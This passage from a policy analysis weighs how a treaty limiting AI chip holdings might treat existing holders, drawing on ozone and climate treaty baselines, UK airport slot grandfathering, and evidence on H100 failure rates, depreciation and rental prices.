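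HFC use in developing countries peaked in 2022, the last year used to set the baseline for most of them. The Ozone Secretariat counts the fall that followed as a significant achievement, since it came before any limit applied. But use would also have peaked and then fallen if companies had bought or produced extra to raise the baseline. The recovery from the pandemic may have contributed to the peak too, so the totals alone aren't enough to tell whether companies did this.

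China's producers had a more direct reason to expand. The government's draft plan, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案*, gives quotas to producers and importers but not to users. Officials divided the production quotas largely by each company's output during a set of reference years, and manufacturers had competed hard for market share in those years, often at very low prices. Four companies received about 73% of the production quota for 2024. The price of R-32, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, more than doubled that year. China had received generous terms as a latecomer, but its domestic quota rule favoured companies that were already large.

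A chip treaty could have the same effect if it gave a developing state a generous limit and the state divided that limit among its companies according to how many chips each had held in the past. India and the other hot countries are in the last month of their HFC reference period, so the data they report in 2027 may show whether their companies also rushed to expand.

### Kyoto, Byrd-Hagel and Paris

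The climate treaties started from the same principle but divided countries more sharply. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed states promised to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7%, the European Union by 8% and Japan by 6%. Developing states had no targets and no date by which they would have to accept any.

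Percentage cuts from 1990 levels let the largest emitters keep the largest allowances. The 1990 baseline also gave Russia a large surplus to sell to other countries without making any cuts, because its target was to stay at the 1990 level and its emissions had already fallen by more than a third when the Soviet economy collapsed.

The US Senate objected to exempting developing countries before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican, against signing any treaty that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries also accepted specific commitments in the same period. The Senate also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution wasn't binding, but ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Bill Clinton's administration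 signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted most of the world, including China and India.

The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. About a year later, China, which had no target under the treaty, overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide. The treaty had no rule that would have moved China into the group of countries with limits as it grew.

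The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced this division with national pledges. Every party must submit a pledge and update it every five years, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. This made it much easier for states to join, including China and India, but nothing ensures that the pledges add up to the agreement's goals. In the third round, most pledges arrived late and together they fell far short of those goals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025年ベレン気候変動会議のサマリー* (2026). The United States left in 2020 even though it could choose its own target, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

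### Contraction and convergence

Aubrey Meyer, a British campaigner who co-founded the Global Commons Institute, proposed a different formula in the 1990s. States would first agree on a falling total for the world's emissions, which is the contraction. Each state's share of the total would then move gradually from its present share of emissions to its share of the world's population, which is the convergence. After *t* years of a convergence that takes *T* years, a state's share is:

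(1 − *t*/*T*) × its share of emissions at the start + (*t*/*T*) × its share of population

Suppose world emissions fall from 100 units to 50 over 20 years, while each country's share of emissions converges to its share of population. A rich country starts with 5% of the world's people and 25% of its emissions, and a poor one starts with 20% of the people and 5% of the emissions.

| Year | World total | Rich country's allowance | Poor country's allowance |
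|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 75 | 11.25 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 10 |

The poor country can double its emissions while world emissions halve. Countries would bargain mostly over the convergence date. If shares took 40 years to converge and the total fell just as fast, the rich country would still have 7.5 units in year 20, three times as many as under the faster schedule, and the poor one would have 6.25.

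The formula gives the leaders a temporary exemption that shrinks every year without another negotiation. It doesn't reward growth after the starting date, or population growth if the population figures are fixed at one date. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution backed the approach in 2000, with convergence by 2050, but no treaty has adopted it. A country like the rich one here would have to make a 90% cut in 20 years, which is far harsher than anything in Kyoto. Some poor countries object that the formula is too lenient, because the rich would keep more than an equal share for decades after already using up much of the atmosphere's room for emissions.

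In 2006, Niklas Höhne, Michel den Elzen and Martin Weiss proposed a variant that would give poor countries more time. Developing countries would begin to converge only once their emissions per person reached a set percentage of the world average. A country would therefore take on limits automatically as it grew. The Kyoto Protocol had no way to make China do this.

### Why the ozone method worked better

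Developing countries had delays under both the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols, so the delay alone can't explain why the United States accepted Montreal and refused Kyoto. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0 in 1988, even though China and India hadn't joined and developing countries would have ten extra years to comply.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. Montreal would cost it $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Kyoto would cost it $325 billion and bring benefits of $12 billion. These figures depend on debatable assumptions, especially about the value of avoiding future climate damage. But Montreal's estimated benefits exceed its costs by so much that the United States would have gained from cutting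 CFCs even if no other country had done so, and it could therefore accept later deadlines for developing countries.

Costs were low because companies could make substitutes. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, and the large chemical firms that sold CFCs expected to sell the replacements too. The Ozone Secretariat similarly argues that limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' approach because many uses of HFCs already had substitutes. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace in 1997.

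Low costs also made developed countries' promise to pay believable. The ozone fund's $4.5 billion comes to about $130 million a year over its lifetime. In the climate talks, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, almost 800 times as much, and reached that level two years late. Much of the climate money was loans, while the ozone fund mostly gives grants for costs that its committee has checked.

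The baselines also mattered less in the end, because a large baseline gave a country no advantage once every country had to stop using CFCs. Under a permanent limit on chip holdings, that advantage would last as long as the treaty did.

AI chips resemble fossil fuels more than CFCs in these respects. A country that gives up chips has no substitute at a similar cost. Payments would also have to be far larger, since all the grants the Fund has ever made would buy only about 265,000 H100-equivalents at the recent average price, fewer than Colossus 1 has.

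A ten-year delay would also be too long for AI chips, because the world's stock of them grows so fast. Its capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while a market growing by 10% a year would take ten years to grow that much. One extra year of unrestricted buying could therefore be worth about as much to a latecomer as a decade was under the ozone rules, provided the latecomer had the money and a willing supplier.

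### Who would count as developing

Older treaties' lists of developing countries would be a poor guide for a chip treaty. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar all count as developing under the Montreal Protocol. So does the UAE, despite its plans to import advanced chips in huge numbers.

China is the hardest case. It has always had developing-country status under the Protocol, and it has received more from the Fund than any other country. But it is close to high-income status, and the World Bank plans to stop lending to it after 2031, according to *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*, a Reuters report in The Standard. When the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022, it also voted 96–0 to declare that China isn't a developing country. The amendment passed by 69–27, so American senators can object to China's status and still accept a treaty that gives it more time.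 They would probably be less willing to give China more time on AI chips, because chips, unlike refrigerants, would help it compete with the United States for military or technological power.

A per-person test like Article 5's would put China among the latecomers. At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned about 42 H100-equivalents for every 1,000 Americans, counting their chips abroad. Chinese companies owned about 0.7 for every 1,000 people in China, and the world average was about 2.4. If the treaty set the threshold at that average, China could more than triple its stock, to about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, before it lost latecomer status. The UAE, with about 11 million people, would lose that status at around 27,000 H100-equivalents.

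Counting chips per person may be fair to individuals, but it measures the danger poorly, because the size of the model a state can train depends on its total number of chips. A test based on total holdings would treat China as an incumbent and India as a latecomer. China would object to being grouped with the United States, especially after the American export controls.

Negotiators could create more than two groups. The Kigali Amendment has four, one of which lists ten countries by name. China could have its own group, with more room to grow than the United States but no claim on a fund for poorer states. South Korea and Singapore set a precedent for this when they got the later ozone deadlines but agreed not to ask the Fund for help. The United States would still have to let its main rival narrow the gap. Any group China joined would also need a rule for leaving it, such as a level of holdings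 at which China's limits automatically matched the American ones.

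## Airport slots and the share reserved for new airlines

Busy airports apply grandfathering to companies instead of states. An airline that used its take-off and landing slots last year may keep them this year, and new airlines get priority for half of the remaining slots. Europe has had this rule since 1993, long enough to see whether reserving a share for newcomers offsets the advantage that grandfathering gives incumbents.

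### How airlines keep slots

A slot is permission to use the runway, terminal and other facilities a flight needs at a congested airport, at a set time and date. An independent coordinator hands out slots free of charge for each summer and winter season. Slots come in series of at least five, at the same time on the same day of the week.

*Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93* (1993) remains part of British law, with amendments, although the UK has left the EU. It entitles an airline that uses at least 80% of a series of slots in one summer to the same series the next summer, with no limit on renewals. An airline that uses less normally loses the whole series. Lost slots go into a pool with returned slots and all new capacity. The coordinator must offer half of the pool to new entrants first, unless they ask for less.

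The Department for Transport's *Airport slot reform* (2023), a British consultation paper, sets out three ways to qualify as a new entrant. In each case, the count includes the slots the airline is asking for:

- It would hold fewer than five slots at the airport that day.
- It would hold fewer than five slots that day for a route within the UK, or between the UK and the European Economic Area, that has fewer than three competitors.
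- It would hold fewer than five slots that day for a non-stop passenger service to a regional airport, on a route that no other airline flies.

An airline can't qualify if it already has more than 5% of the airport's slots that day, or more than 4% of the slots at all the airports that serve the same city.

A return flight takes two slots, so the main test allows a newcomer two return flights a day. IATA (2019), the airlines' trade body, announced that the limit in the industry's worldwide guidelines would rise from five slots to seven, enough for three return flights.

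### What reached newcomers

When the regulation began, British airports had more slots than airlines wanted, so newcomers lost little when incumbents kept theirs. Demand then outgrew capacity. The table shows how many slots the coordinator allocated from the pool at London's two busiest airports.

| Summer | Heathrow: new entrants | Heathrow: incumbents | Gatwick: new entrants | Gatwick: incumbents |
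|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14 | 32 | 128 | 353 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 63 | 193 |
| 2018 | 36 | 0 | 100 | 131 |
| 2019 | 12 | 14 | 42 | 180 |
| 2020 | 8 | 8 | 98 | 259 |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 100 |
| 2022 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 120 |

New entrants received most of Heathrow's pool over the seven summers, but the pool was very small. Heathrow has about 10,000 slots a week. Even if the table counts weekly slots, the 2022 pool was less than 0.2% of that total, and the newcomers' 12 slots were too few for one daily return flight, which needs 14 a week.

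At Gatwick the pool was larger, but newcomers took only 27% of it, probably partly because the available times were poor. ACI EUROPE's *Practices and Recommendations related to New Entrants* (2021), a paper from the airports' association, notes that most pool slots are off-peak.

Incumbents' shares of Heathrow's slots have barely changed. *Airport Slot Reform*, the Department for Transport's impact assessment for the British reforms, says the only major change in 15 years came from an airline merger. In summer 2022 British Airways had 49.9% of the slots, and Virgin Atlantic came second with 4.3%.

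A newcomer can overtake the leaders while other airlines are still giving up slots, as easyJet did at Gatwick. It built up a 53% share there, largely by picking up slots from airlines that left the market. The department doubts that another airline could do the same now that Gatwick is nearly full.

Grandfathering doesn't explain all of British Airways' lead. Atlanta has no comparable slot rule, yet Delta operates most of the flights there because passengers value a large network of connecting flights. British Airways might therefore have stayed first at Heathrow under another rule, though probably with a smaller share.

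### Why airlines rarely sell

Airlines may sell or lease slots to each other, and a good slot is expensive. Continental Airlines disclosed in 2008 that it had paid $209 million for four daily pairs of slots at Heathrow, and Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair in 2016. Most prices stay private. The RPC, the committee that reviews the British government's impact assessments, asked the transport department in *Airport slots regulation* to explain how much a slot costs.

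Airlines seldom sell slots at Heathrow, although in principle a newcomer that could make better use of a slot should be able to buy it. Airlines traded only 2.4% of Heathrow's slots in summer 2019, and about a quarter of the trades over 11 recent seasons were permanent. The rest were leases, which give a small airline little basis for long-term investment.

In its *Advice for DfT on competition impacts of airport slot allocation* (2018), Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains why an incumbent airline may refuse to sell slots to a newcomer that would use them more profitably. Suppose a pair of slots earns the incumbent $1 million a year and would earn the newcomer $3 million. If competition from the newcomer would also cost the incumbent $4 million a year on its other flights, the incumbent would sell only for more than $5 million a year, which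 the newcomer can't pay out of the $3 million it would earn.

An owner of exempt AI chips could make the same calculation about renting them to a competitor. It wouldn't always refuse, since Google already rents chips to Anthropic.

### When governments suspended the 80% rule

In March 2020 the pandemic forced airlines to choose between flying nearly empty planes and losing their slots. The EU suspended the 80% rule for a year, including in Britain, which still followed EU slot rules when the suspension began. In March 2021 the EU set a 50% requirement, while Britain kept the suspension until the end of October. Britain then required 50% use that winter and 70% for the next two seasons, before returning to 80% in March 2023.

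The Department for Transport estimates that this may have prevented about 300,000 empty or nearly empty flights at Heathrow in the first two years. The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that airlines would have flown enough to keep every slot. Some airlines would certainly have flown many such flights. Lufthansa said in December 2021 that it would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots, even under the EU's reduced requirement. Ryanair replied that Lufthansa should sell the seats cheaply.

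The suspension also protected incumbents from newcomers that wanted to expand during the slump. Wizz Air, which wanted to grow at Gatwick, called for the normal rule to return. It eventually acquired 15 daily pairs of slots there from Norwegian, which was shrinking. In summer 2022 Wizz Air had 5.9% of Gatwick's slots, far more than it could have got from the pool.

Britain relaxed the rule again in 2026, during an oil crisis in the Middle East. Airlines could hand back up to 5% of their summer slots, and later another 5%. A table from ACL, the British slot coordinator, *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026), shows that they handed back only 0.54% and then 0.24%. At Heathrow they handed back 4,694 of the 29,060 slots they could have.

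Most airlines apparently wanted to fly, or could already cancel enough flights under the normal 80% rule. The low figures suggest that pointless flying isn't widespread in an ordinary season, though they can't rule it out. The European Commission was stricter than Britain and agreed that high fuel prices alone didn't justify relief, according to CAPA's *ACI EUROPE condemns UK airport slots usage alleviation decision*.

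### Why the reserve keeps newcomers small

To compete with a large incumbent, an airline needs frequent flights, and it has to spread the cost of staff and facilities across them. The new-entrant rule helps an airline start but stops helping once the airline has a few slots. The CMA warned that this could produce many tiny operators that can't challenge the incumbent, which might later buy them or their slots.

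Newcomers also face restrictions that incumbents don't. For two equivalent seasons, such as two summers, they must normally fly the route they applied for and can't sell their new slots. This discourages airlines from applying for free slots just to resell them, but it also makes it harder for a newcomer to drop a route that loses money.

A larger package of slots isn't always enough either. When the owner of British Airways bought the airline bmi in 2012, the European Commission made it give up some Heathrow slots. Virgin Atlantic got 12 daily pairs and used them for flights within Britain, but it closed the service in 2015. Its founder, Richard Branson, blamed the closure on the package, which he said was too small and had too many restrictions.

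The problem could become much bigger if Heathrow gets a third runway, which would allow at least 260,000 more flights a year, according to Airways Magazine's *The UK releases Heathrow expansion blueprint*. Under the present rule, all the new slots would go into the pool, and newcomers would get priority for 130,000 of them. An airline with two return flights a day uses 1,460 slots a year. Under the main test for who counts as a newcomer, the reserve would be enough for 89 airlines of that size, but none of them could use it to build a large network.

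A few larger newcomers might benefit passengers more than many small ones. The department's assessment cites a 2017 study by Calzaretta and colleagues, which found that fares were about 4.5% lower when a route had two competitors instead of one, and fell another 4% with a third. It found no further drop with additional competitors. The study covered airline competition in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of a different slot rule.

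Regulators have known about these weaknesses for years. The European Commission (2011) proposed a broader definition of new entrant and an 85% use requirement, but neither became a permanent part of EU law. The CMA's *Airport slot allocation system reform*, which the UK government published in 2024, suggested a use requirement of 85% or 90%. It also said small changes would bring only marginal benefits while incumbents kept their historic rights, and it preferred auctions.

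### The airlines' case for continuity

Airlines say they need to know they will keep their slots before they buy aircraft, hire crews and build up a route. They also need matching slots at the other end of each flight, so losing one can disrupt a schedule in two countries. Hub airlines add that their passengers benefit from many connections in one place.

The CMA accepts that taking slots away could leave an airline with investments it can't use. It thinks this is much less of a problem for new capacity, since nobody has yet invested in using it. A government could therefore auction new slots without disturbing existing flights, though it would have to stop incumbents from protecting their market power by outbidding everyone else.

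Airlines' need for continuity is a better argument for long-lasting slot rights than for permanent ones. An airline can recover the cost of a new route or aircraft over a fixed number of years, and the British consultation proposed time limits for rights to new slots. Chip owners have an even weaker case for permanent rights, because their hardware lasts only a few years. An exemption covering a chip's working life would protect what they had already spent on it without giving them a larger share permanently.

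### A use test and a reserve for chips

A treaty could require owners to use their exempt chips or lose the exemption. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and enough real work to keep them busy half the time, but must keep them busy 80% of the time. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running pointless calculations for another 30% of the time would cost at most $29 million a year. Replacing the chips would cost about $1.7 billion, so the company would rather pay for the electricity. Inspectors would also find pointless calculations harder to spot than empty planes.

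Ryanair told Lufthansa to sell its empty seats, and the company could likewise make more money by renting out its spare chip time. That would help latecomers, but the company might rather waste the time than help a competitor. Even putting the chips to real use could be a problem, because a treaty meant to slow AI would be penalising owners for leaving chips idle. The treaty would do better to let owners switch chips off without losing the exemption, or to charge them for holding chips they don't need.

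A reserve for new AI firms would need to give each firm enough chips to train a large model. If 100 firms shared 100,000 H100-equivalents equally, each would need more than three years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, running its chips at half their peak speed. Two firms with 50,000 each could do it in about 23 days. Smaller shares would still be useful for running existing models or adapting open ones. Slots at inconvenient hours are also less of a problem for chips than for planes, because a training run can continue overnight.

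Newcomers might find it more profitable to rent their reserved chips to the leaders than to compete with them, as xAI's deal to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic suggests. A treaty could restrict such deals for a few years, as the slot rules do, but a newcomer whose model failed would then be stuck with chips it couldn't use.

Chips wear out, unlike slots, and that is an advantage. Heathrow's pool is nearly empty because airlines can renew their slots forever. If AI chips last three to six years and the right to replace them went to a pool instead of staying with the owner, between a sixth and a third of the exempt capacity would become available in an average year. But owners would then try to keep their old chips running as long as possible.

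## How fast existing chips lose their value

An exemption that covers only existing chips might end by itself as those chips age. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip lasts three to six years, so this could happen quickly, but it depends on what ageing means. A chip can break, its owner can write its value down to zero in the accounts, or newer chips can make it unprofitable to run. These happen at very different speeds, and only breakage removes a chip from the stock without anyone deciding to retire it.

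### The H100 from 2022 to 2026

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and began shipping it that autumn. Customers competed for it during the shortage of 2023 and 2024. By March 2025, Nvidia was selling the next generation, Blackwell. That month, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said chips of the H100's generation were fine for some uses, but "not many", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

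Rental prices also fell at first. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants, puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. The price then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, though most observers had expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed old contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

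The H100's rental price kept rising, from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Akash Network, which sells GPU time, cites a median price of $3.38 in August for customers without a long contract. On 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its rate from $3.85 to $4.50, according to its competitor Spheron.

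The size of the increase is uncertain, because two reports on the same data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz give different figures. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says H100 rents had risen 35% since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) says 54%. The Russian report also says H100 rents fell by about 23% in the first quarter, but SemiAnalysis says they rose, perhaps because short rentals and one-year contracts are different markets. The sources agree that the four-year-old H100 cost more to rent late in 2026 than at the start of the year.

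In China, a seller asked 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in September, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. At the highest rent in the Yangtze River Delta, 85,000 yuan a month, a buyer would need 40 months to earn that back, so the price makes sense only if the buyer expects the server to keep earning until 2030. SMM cautions that a single quote can't establish a market price, and American export controls make H100s unusually scarce in China.

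### How often chips break

The claim in many news reports that 9% of AI chips fail each year comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Tom's Hardware reported, GPU faults interrupted the training 148 times and memory faults interrupted it another 72 times. At that rate, Meta would have lost 9% of its chips in a year if each interruption had destroyed one.

Many interruptions do no lasting damage to the chips. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs, according to *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults. Some of the chips involved in the other failures would have needed only a reset.

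Meta has also reduced its interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Meta traced just under a third of the newer interruptions to the GPUs and their memory, and another 18% to a group of faults that included both GPUs and storage drives. The GPU-related rate is therefore between 3% and 5% per GPU a year, depending on how much of that mixed group is included, and it again counts interruptions, not dead chips.

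Old chips can be very reliable. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 V100s, a 2017 GPU that its builders could get for $60 each. Only one needed replacing in a year of operation. But these chips had already survived years of use, so the weakest of their generation had probably failed earlier.

The longest record of GPU lifespans comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, but researchers disagree about what it shows. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average life of 2.8 years from it and assumes that 30% of chips fail each year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, finds from the survival curves that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the cabinets still worked after three years.

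The counts in *SSH-Net* (2026) fit Goedecke's reading better. *SSH-Net* reports 4,220 failures of the two main types among 19,319 Titan GPUs over almost seven years, or about 22% of the GPUs if none failed twice. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the GPUs that failed. Goedecke also traces the popular claim that GPUs last "three years at most" to one anonymous Google employee in what appears to have been a paid interview.

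Newer chips may be less durable. *Leto* cites a study that found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often on H100s as on A100s, the previous model. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters and sent much of the failed hardware to the vendor for repair. A treaty that banned spare parts would make some of those failures permanent.

If owners can still get repairs, most of this evidence fits a permanent loss of 1% to 10% a year. Nobody has yet tracked a large fleet of H100s into old age, so it is safer to assume a loss near 1% if a treaty relies on chips wearing out, and near 10% if it relies on them lasting.

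### What company accounts assume

A company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it, recording a yearly charge called depreciation. For a $25,000 chip, the charge is $4,167 a year over six years but $8,333 over three, so assuming a longer life raises this year's reported profit even if the company uses the same chips in the same way.

Companies used to assume that servers had much shorter useful lives. Amazon raised its estimate from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and had reached six by 2024. Alphabet, Microsoft and CoreWeave had adopted six years by 2023.

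In January 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* give the faster pace of technology development as a reason. The change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. The same month, Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley (2026) in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*.

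Outsiders have trouble checking these choices. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* points out that none of the five largest spenders lists depreciation separately on its income statement, and new American rules requiring more detail won't apply to most companies until 2028.

The investor Michael Burry turned this into a public dispute in November 2025, when he claimed that Big Tech would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from a Princeton research centre, similarly argued that there were too few buyers for the huge number of chips that would soon be second-hand, and that owners short of electricity would want newer chips that earned more from the same power.

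The research firm Alpine Macro replied that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to Fortune (2025). The firm added that answering users' requests often doesn't need the latest hardware, so a company can make up for older chips by using more of them. Rents in 2026 have supported Alpine Macro's view, but Burry's claim runs to 2028 and a slump could still prove him right.

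The lifespans that companies assume for chips in their accounts would be a poor basis for a treaty. An H100 bought for $25,000 at the end of 2022 and depreciated over six years would have a book value of about $8,300 by the end of 2026. Rented all year at $3 an hour, it would bring in about $26,000 before costs. Its owner would regard a payment of $8,300 for it as confiscation. And if each exemption ended when the chip's book value reached zero, companies could extend the exemptions by assuming longer lifespans.

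### Old chips against new ones

An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. At 1.4 kilowatts and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 costs about 11 cents an hour. The chip's rental price would have to fall by more than 90% before it no longer covered the electricity, though owners also pay for staff and space.

Old chips lose value faster in a data center with no spare electricity, because each uses power that a newer chip could use. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) tested one AI model on several chips and estimated the value of its work per megajoule of energy. The estimate was about $535 for the B200, a Blackwell chip, and about $402 for the H100. The B200's figure is a third higher, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the H200, a newer version of the H100, did slightly worse than the H100.

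Rental prices suggest a similar gain. In August 2026 a B200 rented for about $5.65 an hour and an H100 for close to $3. Nvidia rates the B200 at 1,000 watts and the H100 at 700, so the B200 earns about a third more per watt. At a site with no spare power, each B200 would bring in roughly $12,000 more a year than the H100s it replaced. The chip costs $30,000 to $40,000, so it would take around three years to pay for itself, which gives owners a reason to upgrade but not to do it quickly.

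Many older data centers can't power or cool the newest chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, they can supply and cool roughly 20 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's current large racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. Their owners must either rebuild them or keep renting out older chips.

CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after that model's launch, though the chips may be much younger because Nvidia made A100s until 2024. When the first contract for a batch of its H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, uses its GPUs heavily for five or six years and then more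 lightly for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

Developers eventually stop using old chips for the most demanding work. Epoch AI measured how long after each chip's release developers last used it to train one of the ten largest models of the day. For the V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years. If the H100 follows that pattern, developers will stop using it for the largest training runs in 2026, about four years after its release.

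The H100's generation has also lost value relative to Blackwell, even as its rental prices rose. According to Tunguz, an investor who tracks these prices, a B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more than an H200 in November 2025, but the gap later widened to $1.80. An incumbent with only H100s would therefore lose its lead in building the largest models fairly soon if latecomers could buy newer chips.

### How a stock shrinks

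If a fraction *d* of a stock fails each year and nobody replaces it, the stock left after *t* years is:

S(*t*) = S(0) × (1 − *d*)^*t*

S(0) is the starting stock. If the stock shrinks by 10% a year, half is left after about 6.6 years. The last column of the table shows how long State A's stock of 900,000 H100-equivalents would take to fall to the earlier example's holding limit of 200,000.

| Annual loss | Time until half is left | Share left after five years | Time for A to reach 200,000 |
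|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 86% | 49 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 59% | 14 years |
| 30% (*GATE*'s assumption) | 1.9 years | 17% | 4 years |

The longer periods are only rough, because the formula assumes a constant rate of loss and very old chips probably fail more often.

Now suppose that A and B both lose 10% a year under a freeze with no replacements. After five years A has 531,000 and B, which started with 100,000, has 59,000. The gap has shrunk from 800,000 to 472,000, but A still owns 90% of the total because both stocks shrank at the same rate.

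Ageing helps B much more under a flat limit of 200,000 if A can't replace any chips until it falls below the limit. B can buy up to 200,000 and replace whatever fails, while A's stock shrinks towards the same level. The exemption then ends by itself, but at a loss of 10% a year this takes 14 years, longer than some treaties last.

In practice, the two sides may lose chips at different rates. More than 60% of the capacity sold by mid-2026 was less than a year old, and the largest buyers own most of it. A latecomer with second-hand chips could lose them sooner. If A lost 5% a year and B lost 15%, A's lead would grow from nine times to almost 16 times in five years, even though both stocks were shrinking.

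### Three replacement rules

A treaty also needs a replacement rule, which determines whether owners may replace worn-out exempt chips, and with what. Suppose all of A's and B's chips are H100s, 10% of the original chips fail each year, and the only replacement on sale is the B300, which counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The table shows A's and B's capacity after five years, assuming no replacement chips fail in that time.

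| Rule | A's capacity | B's capacity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 531,000 | 59,000 | 472,000 |
| One chip for one chip | 1,453,000 | 161,000 | 1,291,000 |
| Equal capacity | 900,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 |

If A and B replace their chips one for one, A never owns more than 900,000, so it complies with a freeze on the number of chips. Its capacity still grows by 61% in five years and would reach 2.25 million H100-equivalents once it had replaced every H100. B's capacity grows at the same rate, so A's stays nine times as large, but the gap between them widens by almost half a million H100-equivalents in those five years.

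The result would be worse for B if owners could replace chips that still worked. A could swap its whole stock at once for about $39 billion, at $43,000 per B300. If B couldn't afford any, A would have 22.5 times B's capacity without increasing its number of registered chips. Letting owners replace only failed chips would prevent this, but it would also give them a reason to break working H100s, so inspectors would have to establish why each chip failed.

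An equal-capacity rule removes that incentive, because an owner may install only two B300s for every five H100s it loses. The owner still benefits, since two B300s use about a fifth less electricity than five H100s. The rule's weak point is that it measures peak capacity, which doesn't reflect how much agent work a chip can do. Epoch estimates that Blackwell chips had half of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026 but 73% of its agent capacity, so they could do about 2.7 times as much agent work per unit of peak capacity as other chips. Even if that ratio were only half as large in practice, A's capacity to run agents could grow by 35% with no change in its registered capacity.

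Forbidding replacement avoids these problems but eventually takes computing away from everyone, including hospitals and universities. A treaty draft on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, discusses banning all production of new AI chips if states couldn't monitor production or prevent smuggling, and acknowledges that the world would lose the chips' other uses. The ban would be worst for a latecomer with no chips, since it couldn't buy any new ones.

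### Why a freeze would make old chips last longer

Old chips lose value largely because new ones arrive. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that AI assets depreciate mainly because of frontier progress and competitors' innovation, and only secondarily because of decay. A limit on new chips would therefore slow the loss of value in old ones.

The chip shortage of 2026 gives some idea of how a treaty limit would affect the value of existing chips. CNAS (2026) reports that an executive at Broadcom, which designs chips for Google, said TSMC was reaching the limits of its production capacity. CNAS also found that demand had more than offset the fall in prices that better efficiency would normally bring. SemiAnalysis argues that higher rents lengthen the economic life of existing GPUs, and it reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts through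 2028.

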